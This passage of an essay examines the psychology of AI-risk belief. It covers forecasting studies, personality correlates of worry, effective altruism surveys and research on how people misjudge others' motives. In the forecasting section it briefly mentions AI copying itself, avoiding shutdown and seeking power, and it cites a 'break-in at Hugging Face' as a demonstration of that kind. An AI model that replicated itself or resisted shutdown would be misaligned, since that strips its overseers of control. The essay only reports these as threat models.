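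The two groups barely converged. In the institute's 2024 summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments do not explain the whole drop.

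The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups agreed that powerful AI was likely, giving it about a 90 per cent chance by 2100. They also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every respect, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Such disagreements compound when a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Suppose it requires four, and one person gives each a 67 per cent chance, given the ones before. She should put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent. Someone who gives each a 19 per cent chance should put it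 at about 0.13 per cent. The figures are invented, but two people can differ more than a hundredfold in this way without either thinking the other's estimate for any one step is absurd.

The two groups approached the four questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from the fate of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was higher in openness to experience, but the study did not measure this.

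So two months of argument was not enough to bring these people together. People with different views about how the world changes can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same argument, so their disagreement doesn't prove a hidden motive. But Rosenberg and colleagues do not rule out motivated reasoning, and both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because people trust their peers to notice new evidence, though they may also want to fit in. The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how an undecided person would respond.

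The headline figures also overstate the gap. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned participants put it at 40 per cent. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which does not help Evans's argument.

The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). A working paper by other researchers, *Why They Disagree*, looks for the source of the disagreement by breaking down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This approach can locate a disagreement without guessing at anyone's motives, but podcast guests may not state the premises that matter most to them.

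Before the collaboration, the institute ran a larger tournament that revealed the same split between superforecasters and experts. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. This counts against the assumption that AI will change slowly, but it does not show that either group was wrong about extinction.

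The sceptics in the collaboration had said they would take the danger more seriously if an independent group found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, or if AI sought power in harmful ways. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real demonstration of the sort they had asked for, though it did not quite meet either condition. If the institute asked the same 11 people the original question now, their answers would show how much such evidence changes their views.

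## Are worried people more anxious, or more drawn to ideas?

Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, several research groups have tested people's personalities as well as asking them about AI. Most of these tests cover the Big Five personality traits: neuroticism (a lasting tendency to become worried and upset easily), openness to experience (curiosity, imagination and a liking for new things), conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness.

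People who worry about unfriendly AI should score high on neuroticism if anxiety causes their worry, and high on openness or need for cognition if a love of bold ideas causes it. Need for cognition is a separate measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

### Neuroticism among the public

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. One randomly chosen group first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes, and then everyone answered questions about AI, personality, self-esteem, social life and loneliness. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who scored higher on neuroticism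 or loneliness viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, sociable or at ease with technology viewed it more favourably.

This fits the anxiety explanation, but the wording of the statements may have contributed to the result. Someone who worries easily is more likely to agree with any statement that begins "I worry that", whether or not it is about AI. Asking for a probability instead would avoid some of this bias, because people can give a high or low estimate regardless of how anxious they are.

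Results from other samples are mostly similar. In Germany and China, neuroticism was the only Big Five trait consistently associated with negative attitudes to AI, and the effect was small in both countries. In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, more neurotic students had more negative attitudes, and more open students had more positive ones. Among the Chinese medical students in *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, more neurotic students worried slightly more about data privacy, and more open students again had more favourable views of AI.

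The exception is *Attitudes Towards AI*, in which Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave 298 people several personality tests and a new twelve-item questionnaire on attitudes to AI. They had predicted that neurotic people would be more negative and open people more positive, but they reported different predictors. Agreeable and younger people liked AI more, and people prone to believe in conspiracies liked it less. Agreeableness is an unreliable guide too, since the agreeable nursing students were more negative than their classmates. When neuroticism has made a difference, it has at least been in the same direction each time.

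### Gloom, loneliness and religion

Neuroticism combines several unpleasant feelings, and fear may not be the one that matters most. In another sample, 351 English speakers filled in a 112-item questionnaire with separate scales for fear, anger and sadness, and rated five statements about AI. One statement was that AI will destroy humankind, so this study comes closer than most to asking about catastrophe. People who scored higher on any of the three emotions were more negative about AI. Sadness had the strongest link, and it was most closely tied to the statement that AI will destroy humankind.

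The sadness scale rests on a theory that sadness evolved as distress at separation from other people. That matches the finding about loneliness in Guingrich and Graziano's survey and suggests a different explanation from the one about the nervous programmer. A lonely or dejected person may expect the future to go badly, including AI. But sadness and fear tend to occur in the same people, so a statistical procedure that picks the single best predictor can select one over the other by chance. The participants had also come to a website that offered them their personality scores, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

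The same study also found that people who described themselves as more spiritual had more negative views of AI, which none of the explanations predicts. The link was weak, and the researchers said it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of links they had tested. But *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that more religious Americans expected worse consequences from the singularity. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people about 16 possible concerns over AI. Spirituality and being a woman were the only characteristics that helped predict how concerned a person was, and neither helped much.

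Perhaps some religious people already expect the world to end and find it easy to believe that AI will be the means. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* describes a survey of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans in which about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. A pollster who asks only about AI can't distinguish these people from people who worry because they have read Bostrom. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that those who expected a divinely ordained end were less willing to support measures meant to prevent it, so they probably don't donate to safety institutes.

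### Disliking AI and expecting a catastrophe

Most of these researchers measured whether people like AI, which doesn't show whether they expect it to kill everyone. Someone who dislikes AI because it might take her job can find that idea ridiculous, and someone who enjoys using AI all day can believe it.

Coelho and colleagues asked 159 Americans how they felt about AI in general and, separately, how much they feared the singularity. People who liked AI more tended to fear the singularity less, but the correlation was only −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link. The average participant was mildly positive about AI but also leaned slightly towards agreeing with statements such as "I fear for future generations". If the researchers had asked only about AI in general, they would have missed that worry.

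Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, separated expectation from approval more directly. They asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next ten years, including that it will raise living standards and that it will see humans as a threat. People rated how likely, risky, useful and good each development was. The average ratings of risk and usefulness almost completely predicted how good people thought a development was, while its likelihood had no significant connection with how good they thought it was. So people do not seem to expect the developments they dislike any more or less than the ones they like. This analysis compares statements rather than people, so a person who dislikes AI more than her neighbours do might also expect worse from it than they do.

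*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) treated the belief that ChatGPT endangers humanity as a separate attitude from general views of AI. In a Serbian sample of 472, people with negative views of AI were more likely to hold this belief. This is some evidence that the two attitudes are related, but researchers who want to study the belief still need to ask about it directly.

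When neurotic people explain what bothers them about AI, they mostly mention things other than the argument that a machine would resist being switched off. Purdue University reports that the psychologists Woo and Park sorted people's opinions of AI by personality. The most neurotic felt worst about AI in general because of the threat to jobs, private information and personal autonomy. To Woo's surprise, they also tended to judge AI's sociability favourably.

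The results on openness are even harder to apply to the enthusiasm explanation. Open people like AI more in several samples, but this doesn't show that a taste for new ideas makes people less worried, because many of the early worriers about unfriendly AI were transhumanists. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares attitudes across many countries and finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology is the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. The young Yudkowsky would have scored very high on that question, and the older one might too. A questionnaire about liking AI would place them both among the optimists.

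Research on bias in optimists has the same problem. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces a scale meant to identify people who see AI's benefits and neglect its dangers. Among 543 participants, scores on the scale overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people view AI positively or negatively. Such a scale may mostly measure how much people like AI, rather than whether they neglect its dangers.

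### What a small correlation means

Even if dislike is a fair substitute for worry, the link with personality is weak. Sadness was the best emotional predictor among the 351 English speakers, and it accounted for 3.7 per cent of the differences in how negative they were about AI. That is a correlation of about 0.19 (the square root of 0.037).

Suppose neuroticism and worry about AI have a correlation of 0.2, and take 200 people, half of them above the median in neuroticism. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, the share of the more neurotic half who are also above the median in worry is

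½ + arcsin(0.2) ÷ π ≈ 0.56

where the arcsine is in radians. So about 56 of the 100 more neurotic people are among the bigger worriers, compared with 44 of the 100 calmer ones. If you had to guess whether a stranger was in the more worried half, and knew only her neuroticism score, you would be right 56 times in 100. A coin would be right 50 times.

The true link may be somewhat stronger, because short questionnaires are imprecise. A person who answers three questions about AI might answer them differently on another day, and this sort of noise hides part of any real connection. For the 351 English speakers, the three negative statements about AI had an internal consistency of 0.62 and the sadness scale 0.83, where 1 would mean that the items agree perfectly. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two:

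0.19 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.83) ≈ 0.27

At that strength, sadness would still account for only about 7 per cent of the differences in how much people worry, and the split would be 59 to 41.

Clearer Thinking found that the characteristics in its model accounted for only 8 per cent of the differences in concern. The other 92 per cent could come from arguments, friends, newspapers, temperament or participants' mistakes in answering, so we can't assume that argument explains it. Weak results of this kind count against the claim that worry about AI is mostly a symptom of an anxious personality, but they don't show what mostly explains it.

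A weak correlation between worry about AI and neuroticism can matter more among the most worried people. Someone who worries more than about 98 per cent of people is two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average. If the correlation is 0.2 throughout the population, people that worried should on average be 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in neuroticism. If the people who spend their evenings and careers on AI risk are simply the most worried part of the general public, they should be noticeably more neurotic than everyone else.

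### The effective altruism movement

Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, and concern about unfriendly AI grew partly within their movement. The movement's 2018 annual survey included an optional personality section, and 1,602 people answered at least some of it. The results came out in 2024.

Men in the movement were less neurotic than other men their age, by about 0.39 standard deviations at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40, although people had often predicted that members would be neurotic. A typical man in the movement in his twenties was calmer than roughly 65 per cent of men his age. Our extrapolation from the public would put a very worried person almost exactly as far above the average for neuroticism as he was below it.

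Members did enjoy thinking. They averaged 4.35 out of 5 for need for cognition, measured by agreement with statements such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me", and the most common answer to each was the highest possible. Samples of the general public in the United States and Britain scored lower. Part of the gap is probably because most members were men, who tend to score higher on this measure, but the researchers doubted that this explained all of it.

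Openness did not stand out in the same way. Members averaged 5.48 out of 7, but when the researchers compared them with other people of the same age and sex, the differences they singled out were in neuroticism and conscientiousness. The typical member therefore seems to like hard thinking, but not necessarily anything strange and new. This is a problem for the version of the enthusiasm explanation in which novelty attracts people. It is also what we would expect if argument persuades people, because those who enjoy following a long argument are more likely to finish one.

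These figures have several limitations. The test had only two items for each trait. For neuroticism, people rated how well "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" described them, and a person who wants to be thought rational may prefer the second pair. The section was optional, so members who like filling in questionnaires about themselves are probably overrepresented. Most importantly, members of the movement weren't necessarily worried about AI, and many cared most about global poverty or farm animals.

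The movement may also put anxious people off. Participants in a discussion of the results pointed out that members have to tolerate risk, that a lot of the work depends on short grants, and that people who want to be sure of doing good may find it upsetting to calculate how much good they do. One compared the members to air-traffic controllers, whose job is so stressful that most of the people who do it don't get anxious easily. If so, anxious people might worry about AI at home while calmer people go to the conferences. The survey has no data on those who stayed away or left.

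In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 people who worked on the movement's causes for at least five hours a week, and they scored higher on neuroticism than the 2018 respondents had. Greater commitment doesn't seem to be the reason, since the 2018 respondents who volunteered more than five hours a week were, if anything, slightly calmer than the rest. The movement could have become more anxious over those six years, as AI went from a remote prospect to a daily news story. But the two surveys used different personality tests, which alone could produce such a gap.

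### Personality and the choice of cause

Comparing members with one another avoids some of these problems, because they all joined the same movement but only some chose AI. If neuroticism or a love of ideas makes people worry about AI, members who put AI first should score higher on that trait than members who put malaria first.

The researchers who ran the survey scored each person by subtracting their average priority for poverty and mental health from their average priority for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's future. Neither neuroticism nor need for cognition was reliably linked to a higher score once the researchers had allowed for age and sex. The clearest link was with perspective taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else. People who did less of it were slightly more inclined to favour the long-term threats. One of the researchers said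 the links between personality and priorities were too small to matter much in practice, and thought this was worth knowing because some people would expect large ones.

A student in the movement had already used the same survey to look at AI separately. For each of eleven causes, the student compared the Big Five traits of people who called it the top priority with those of people who would give it no resources at all. The student had predicted that openness would go with putting AI first, but it did not. People who put nuclear security first were more open than those who would give it nothing. People who put animal welfare first were less emotionally stable than those who would give that cause nothing, so if anxiety was drawing people to any cause, it was most likely animal welfare.

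But these results are fragile. Testing five traits against eleven causes made 55 comparisons, and chance alone should make two or three of them look significant at the usual threshold. Ten looked significant, which seems like more than luck, but the same people appear in many of the comparisons, so one unusual group could have produced several of the results. Very few members would give a cause nothing, and those who would may be unusual in other ways. A researcher who had earlier looked for links using everybody's answers found almost no links.

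Love of ideas, or need for cognition, may help explain why people joined the movement, even though it isn't linked to which members chose AI. If almost every member chooses the highest answer on it, the trait can't distinguish one member from another. The same is true of neuroticism, to a lesser degree, if the most anxious people never joined. Still, within the movement, an unusually anxious temperament doesn't seem to explain who chose AI.

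The survey also took place in 2018, when the danger seemed more remote. A similar survey of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might give very different results.

### Whether the anxiety comes before the belief

If researchers did find that people who expect an AI catastrophe are more anxious than average, the belief might have caused the anxiety. Hinton had not slept properly for months when he talked about his change of mind, and some readers of Roko's Basilisk reportedly suffered distress. After a year of such strain, a person might truthfully describe herself as "anxious, easily upset", and a psychologist could mistakenly conclude that her neuroticism had led her to worry about AI.

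The best evidence on this comes from a study of an older fear, nuclear war. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) surveyed pupils at ten Finnish high schools in the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. They asked how often the pupils had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks, and measured trait anxiety, meaning how anxious a person generally is. In 1995 they sent the volunteers another questionnaire about recent strain, depression, sleeplessness and similar problems. After they excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991, 626 people remained, most of them women. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published counts.

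| In 1990–91 | Number | High distress score in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never feared nuclear war | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Feared it less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Feared it once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |
| Low trait anxiety | 193 | 13% | 1 |
| Middling trait anxiety | 290 | 33% | 2.58 |
| High trait anxiety | 143 | 51% | 4.48 |

Among pupils who had feared nuclear war at least weekly, the odds of a high distress score about five years later (the number who had one divided by the number who did not) were 2.27 times as high as among those who never had. Some of that difference could be because anxious teenagers fear many things, including nuclear war, and remain anxious. But when the researchers adjusted for trait anxiety and an immature style of coping with stress, the ratio fell only to 2.01. Among pupils with similar general anxiety and coping styles,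 those who often feared nuclear war were still more likely to be distressed later.

That is some evidence that fear of a catastrophe is more than an expression of general anxiety, and that it may itself do harm. But the pupils did not take the distress questionnaire in 1990, so some may already have been unwell without having sought help. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear could have been a sign of an underlying vulnerability. The table also shows that general anxiety predicted later distress much better than fear of nuclear war did.

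A more basic limitation for our purpose is that the study followed the effects of fear, while the anxiety explanation concerns its causes. To test that explanation, the researchers would have needed to measure the pupils' anxiety before the crisis and then see who became afraid.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on alert, Google searches about nuclear war rose sharply. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports that nearly half of the Czech university students surveyed were concerned about a nuclear accident, and nearly a quarter had begun to prepare for one, for instance by looking for a bomb shelter or storing food. Students who were more afraid of nuclear war also scored higher on anxiety and depression. How often they followed news of the war made only a little difference.

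The Czech students answered all the questions at the same time, so their fear may have caused their anxiety or the other way round. Still, the example suggests that two of our explanations could both be right, with an event raising the general level of fear and temperament affecting who ends up most afraid. Neuroticism changes slowly, so it can't explain why a whole country becomes more afraid of nuclear war in a week, or why so many more American liberals worried about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023. But it could help explain why, of two people who read the same article about Hugging Face, only one lies awake afterwards.

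If belief in AI catastrophe caused a lot of lasting anxiety, it might have shown up in the effective altruism movement, where people had talked about the danger for years. One of the survey's researchers doubted that membership made people much more likely to call themselves anxious, and said that separate data on members' mental health did not suggest it either. But that is an average over everyone in the movement, including those who worked on malaria, so a few hundred people could easily have been miserable about AI without changing it much.

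### A study that could separate the explanations

To find out which comes first, researchers would have to recruit people who haven't yet thought much about unfriendly AI, such as university students in their first week. They would measure each student's neuroticism, openness and need for cognition with long questionnaires. They would also ask a friend or parent to rate the student on the same ones, because how students describe themselves may change with their mood. They would then follow up with the students every six months for about five years.

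Each time, researchers would ask the person for the probability of an AI catastrophe and, separately, how much she liked AI and how upset she felt about it. They would also ask about pandemics, nuclear war and at least one danger that is serious but boring. It would be useful to know what she had read and which of her friends were already worried.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If anxiety produces the belief, students who were neurotic at the start should later give higher probabilities for all the dangers, and a student's estimate should tend to rise after an unusually anxious period. If the belief produces the anxiety, her estimate should rise first and her sleep should get worse afterwards. If a love of bold ideas produces the belief, students who start with a high need for cognition or high openness should read a lot about AI and little about the boring danger, and their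 estimates for AI should rise even when they have come across no new argument.

Persuasion is harder to isolate because people choose what they read. The researchers could offer every student a free short course and assign the topic at random. Half would study the arguments for and against an AI catastrophe, and the other half something equally gloomy, such as antibiotic resistance. If the arguments matter, the first group's estimates of AI risk should change more than the second group's, among both calm and nervous students. If gloom matters instead, both courses should raise those estimates by about the same amount.

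The study would have to be large, because few students would become seriously worried. If 2 per cent did, a study of 10,000 students would have 200 worried people to compare with the rest, enough to detect a difference in neuroticism of about 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many students. Most of them would also have to keep answering questions for five years, and the researchers would especially need to keep those who might stop because the questions frightened them.

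In a cheaper version, researchers could contact people who took a personality test before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, perhaps for a long-running study of health or income, and ask for their probability of an AI catastrophe. The researchers would learn nothing about month-to-month changes, and many of these people would already have heard of the danger from films when they took the test. But very few of them could have been anxious then because they expected AI to kill them, so a link between their old neuroticism scores and their present estimates would be much better evidence for the anxiety explanation than any survey that asks about both at the same time.

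## How well people judge one another's motives

Evans and Andreessen had no personality scores for the people worried about AI. They inferred those people's motives from what they said and what they might gain by saying it. Almost everyone does this in an argument. Psychologists have tested how accurate it is by comparing people's guesses about others with what the others report about themselves.

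### Guesses about money

Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, asked undergraduates whether they would give blood for nothing or for $15, and how many of their peers would. According to the essay *startling differences between humans*, 63 per cent said they would do it for nothing and 73 per cent for $15, a difference that could be due to chance. The students guessed that only 32 per cent of their peers would do it for nothing and 62 per cent for $15. They therefore expected the money to matter about three times as much to their peers as they said it did to themselves.

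The study was small, but its result has held up. Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated it with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, and both groups again overestimated the effect of payment, by just under 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers also repeated a study of opinions, which is closer to the dispute about AI. People overestimated how much a person's views on smoking policy depend on whether that person smokes, by 0.75 standard deviations in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

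These comparisons rely on what people say about how money affects them. One reader of the essay objected that people flatter themselves, and that a real blood drive would get much closer to 32 per cent than to 63. The true figure is lower still, since only about 3 per cent of people give blood. But people can exaggerate their willingness to give without understating the effect of $15 on them. The essay cites a review of research on paying donors that found no conclusive effect, though the studies it covered were not very good.

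In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, Heath (1999) asked 74 business students at the University of Chicago to rank eight reasons for working by how important each was to them. The students then predicted the average ranking for their classmates and for managers and customer service staff at Citibank. To encourage careful guesses, Heath offered $10 to anyone whose predictions were accurate enough.

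| Reason for working | Students' own ranking | Their prediction for service staff | Service staff's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Job security | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Benefits | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Praise from a manager | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Feeling good about oneself | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Developing skills | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Doing something worthwhile | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Learning new things | 1 | 8 | 3 |

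The students would have judged the service staff's motives better by guessing at random. About half expected to win the prize, and 12 per cent did. If they had assumed that everyone else shared their own motives, 62 per cent would have won.

The service staff may have given respectable answers instead of true ones. But vanity doesn't easily explain why the students thought other people cared so much more about job security, since wanting it is nothing to be ashamed of.

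The students did much better with their classmates, so knowing the people one is judging may help, but it doesn't eliminate mistakes. In a survey of 486 people preparing for law school, 64 per cent said an interest in the law had drawn them to it. Only 12 per cent thought this was true of their peers, and most thought their peers were after the money.

Heath thinks outsiders misjudge employees' motives because they can see a salary in a contract but can't directly see someone's interest in her work. Employees get used to their salary and stop noticing it. If Heath is right, outsiders overestimate how much pay motivates AI researchers, and the researchers themselves underestimate it.

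People also distrust unselfish explanations. According to Miller's theory, as described by Ylikoski (2022) in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, listeners believe someone who admits to a selfish motive because she has no obvious reason to lie, but they suspect that someone who claims to be helping is hiding something. To avoid this suspicion, people present their generosity as self-interest, for example by giving to a charity in exchange for candles they don't need. A safety researcher who says he does the job only for the interesting work and the pay may therefore be more worried than he admits.

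Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, confirmed in a sample of 501 people that observers judge a choice as less ethical when someone makes it for both charitable and commercial reasons than when the reasons are purely selfish. Anyone paid to try to prevent a catastrophe has such mixed reasons, so an accusation of profiting may sound worse against them than against a salesman who never claimed to be doing good.

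### What a charge of money is worth

People tend to overestimate how much money motivates others, so a reader should give less weight to the claim that people warn about AI for the money. But the claim may still be true of some of them. Suppose a critic thinks that money chiefly explains what 60 of an institute's 100 employees say about AI, and the true number is 20. The critic has misjudged 40 people but is right about the other 20, and a study of blood donors can't show which 20 those are.

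An average can also hide opposite responses. *Help Is in Your Blood* describes research suggesting that payment may recruit young and first-time blood donors but put off regular ones, who feel it slights their generosity. Higher salaries at safety institutes could likewise attract some newcomers and embarrass some veterans.

Employers don't need to sway the average person. *Financial Incentives Are Weaker Than Social Incentives But Very Important Anyway* (2019) describes a boss who offers double pay for the night shift and needs only one employee to accept. Over time, an organisation that rewards people for the wrong thing may also lose those who object. *startling differences between humans* gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its employees to meet impossible sales targets and fired those who refused or complained. Many of those who remained opened fake accounts in customers'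 names.

Miller and Ratner's students are therefore a poor guide to a highly paid team at an AI company, which may have attracted people who care more than most about pay. They are a better guide to the ordinary LessWrong members of 2015, most of whom earned no money from worrying about AI.

### Judging opponents and oneself

Conflict makes people judge their opponents' motives more harshly. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Members of each group thought their own side acted more from love of its own people than from hatred of its opponents, and that the other side acted more from hatred than from love. Democrats and Republicans did not differ in this, according to the paper's *Supporting Information*.

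According to Boston College, Young suggested that this happens because people often see members of their own side caring for one another, but see their rivals only "during moments of heated conflict". A sceptic who meets worried people only in online arguments about regulation sees them at their most combative, and doesn't see that worry keeps some of them awake.

Offering people money for accurate answers reduced this error, whereas Heath's offer of $10 made little difference to his students. Perhaps partisans partly know that their opponents are less hateful than they claim, and admit it when they are paid to be accurate, while the business students sincerely believed the wrong theory. The comparison with the dispute about AI is loose, because most sceptics and worried people are not enemies, and their accusations concern money and vanity more than hatred.

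People are also slow to suspect themselves of the faults they find in others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross tested this in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They told Stanford students about several common biases, such as taking credit for success while denying blame for failure. On average, the students said they were less prone to these biases than other Americans.

In another of their studies, students compared themselves with their peers on good and bad qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to overrate themselves, and asked whether this had affected the ratings. Most of those who had rated themselves favourably insisted that they had been accurate or even too modest. Learning about a bias evidently does little to help people notice it in themselves. LessWrong members had read a great deal about bias, but they may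 have been no better at this than Evans.

### Why a sincere denial settles little

When biased people look for bias in their own thinking, they usually find what seem to be good reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct knowledge of what caused their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked.

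Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. So the participants seemed to be reporting what usually causes such a choice, not something they had observed in their own minds.

This makes people's admissions about their motives as doubtful as their denials. Some of Valentine's readers recognised themselves in his account of fear as an escape from old pain, and they may have been right. But a plausible explanation of why people worry will appeal to many of them, including some who worry for another reason.

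Someone who has thought about AI for ten years knows much more about how she reached her opinion than someone who picks stockings in a few seconds knows about that choice. She can remember what she read, when she first became worried and when she was first paid to work on AI. Those facts are better evidence of why she holds her opinion than her impression of which one changed her mind.

Some motives are also easier to notice than others. Anxiety is probably the easiest, because it keeps people awake and makes their hearts pound. People usually know when they are enjoying an idea, too. A steady salary is harder to notice as a motive. The people Heath questioned thought it would be easier to get used to outside rewards such as pay than to inner ones, "to the point you wouldn't notice it anymore". An expiring grant would make people think about the money again.

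The wish for admiration is probably the hardest motive to notice in oneself, because a person who realised she was giving warnings to feel like a rescuer would lose some of that feeling. If worried people admit to anxiety more often than to vanity, that may be partly because anxiety is easier to notice and less embarrassing.

People may notice a motive without noticing how it affects them. The shoppers could see where the stockings lay but did not realize that the position influenced them. Likewise, an anxious person can know that she is anxious without knowing whether her anxiety has raised her estimate of the risk.

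### Explaining the sceptics

People who worry about AI also try to explain the sceptics' motives. In its guide to the subject, PauseAI suggests that people underestimate the chance of disaster because they expect life to go on as normal. It says they also avoid thinking about their own death and dislike giving up the belief that sensible people are in charge. When scientists warn of danger, according to PauseAI, people look for a more comfortable explanation, such as that the scientists want money or attention. This theory would explain Evans's essay as a symptom of denial.

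The guide is kinder than Evans and asks readers to be patient with people who deny the danger, but its evidence about them is no better. Its examples come from real disasters. Survivors of the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers. Managers at the space shuttle programme disregarded an engineer who predicted that the Challenger would explode. Anyone who looks only at disasters will find many people who were too calm, because few writers record the warnings that people ignored without harm. The guide concedes that every prediction of the end of the world has so far been wrong, so someone who remembers those predictions has a reason to doubt the next one, whether or not she fears death.

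If sceptics were avoiding something frightening, we would expect them to avoid the subject, and some probably do. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study typically spent more time on it than the concerned participants did. Because these sceptics had agreed to take part, they would not have included people who could not bear to think about AI risk.

Fear of ridicule explains why people keep quiet about the risks of AI better than it explains why they doubt them. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried, but he evidently was worried anyway.

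Some people may also doubt that AI is dangerous because they dislike alarmists. An engineer who sees an activist shouting that everyone will die may decide that the subject attracts cranks and never hear the argument. He may even do this on principle, since Cegłowski recommended judging strange beliefs partly by the people who hold them. Researchers could test the effect by having a calm speaker present the argument to one group and a frantic speaker present the same argument to another. If dislike of alarmists matters, the second group should give lower odds of catastrophe, but this wouldn't show how many sceptics formed their opinion that way.

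Yampolskiy's suggestion that careers and stock options make AI researchers complacent deserves as much skepticism as Evans's charge, because it is also a guess about how money affects other people. Bengio's account of his own resistance is somewhat better evidence, because he can remember which thoughts he avoided, but he too may have settled on a plausible story.

### Wei Dai's check on himself

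The programmer Wei Dai applied the method to himself in 2012. He criticized the Singularity Institute's plan to form a team to build friendly AI, though he did not deny the danger of AI. He preferred work on copying human minds into computers or making people more intelligent. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he looked for an irrational cause of that preference.

He noticed that he tended to start out too optimistic about a technology and become more pessimistic as he learned the details, so he was most optimistic about the technologies he knew least. He had once been taken with the ideas of the cypherpunks, who hoped to protect people's freedom with cryptography, but gave up on them after inventing some of the key technology himself. He might be hopeful about copying minds only because he hadn't yet studied the difficulties.

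Dai declined to explain the other critics this way because he didn't want to offend them. But he concluded that he could not trust any of the critics, including himself, and he doubted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better at reasoning about the subject.

One commenter thought that the critics' disagreement proved much less than this. If three critics each choose ten of 10,000 possible research projects, always including the best one, their lists contain at most 28 different projects, so a bad project will almost certainly be on none of them. But if each critic picks a favourite at random from his list, all three will pick the best project only one time in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). The critics can therefore be right to reject a plan even though they can't agree on an alternative. Dai replied that much of the error in real opinions probably comes from biases that don't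 cancel out, and that anyone who tried to correct for them would probably be biased too.

His way of examining himself was still better than guessing at a stranger's motives, because he didn't have to see what caused his opinions. He compared his first opinion of a technology with his opinion after studying it. This also gave him a prediction he could test. If he spent six months studying how to copy a mind, he should become less hopeful about it, and if he didn't, he had probably misjudged himself.

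Dai relied on his memory of his earlier opinions, but people who have written about AI for years can check what they wrote. A sceptic could look up what he once thought AI would be unable to do by now, and a worried person could look up when she expected disaster.

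## What a motive says about whether the belief is true

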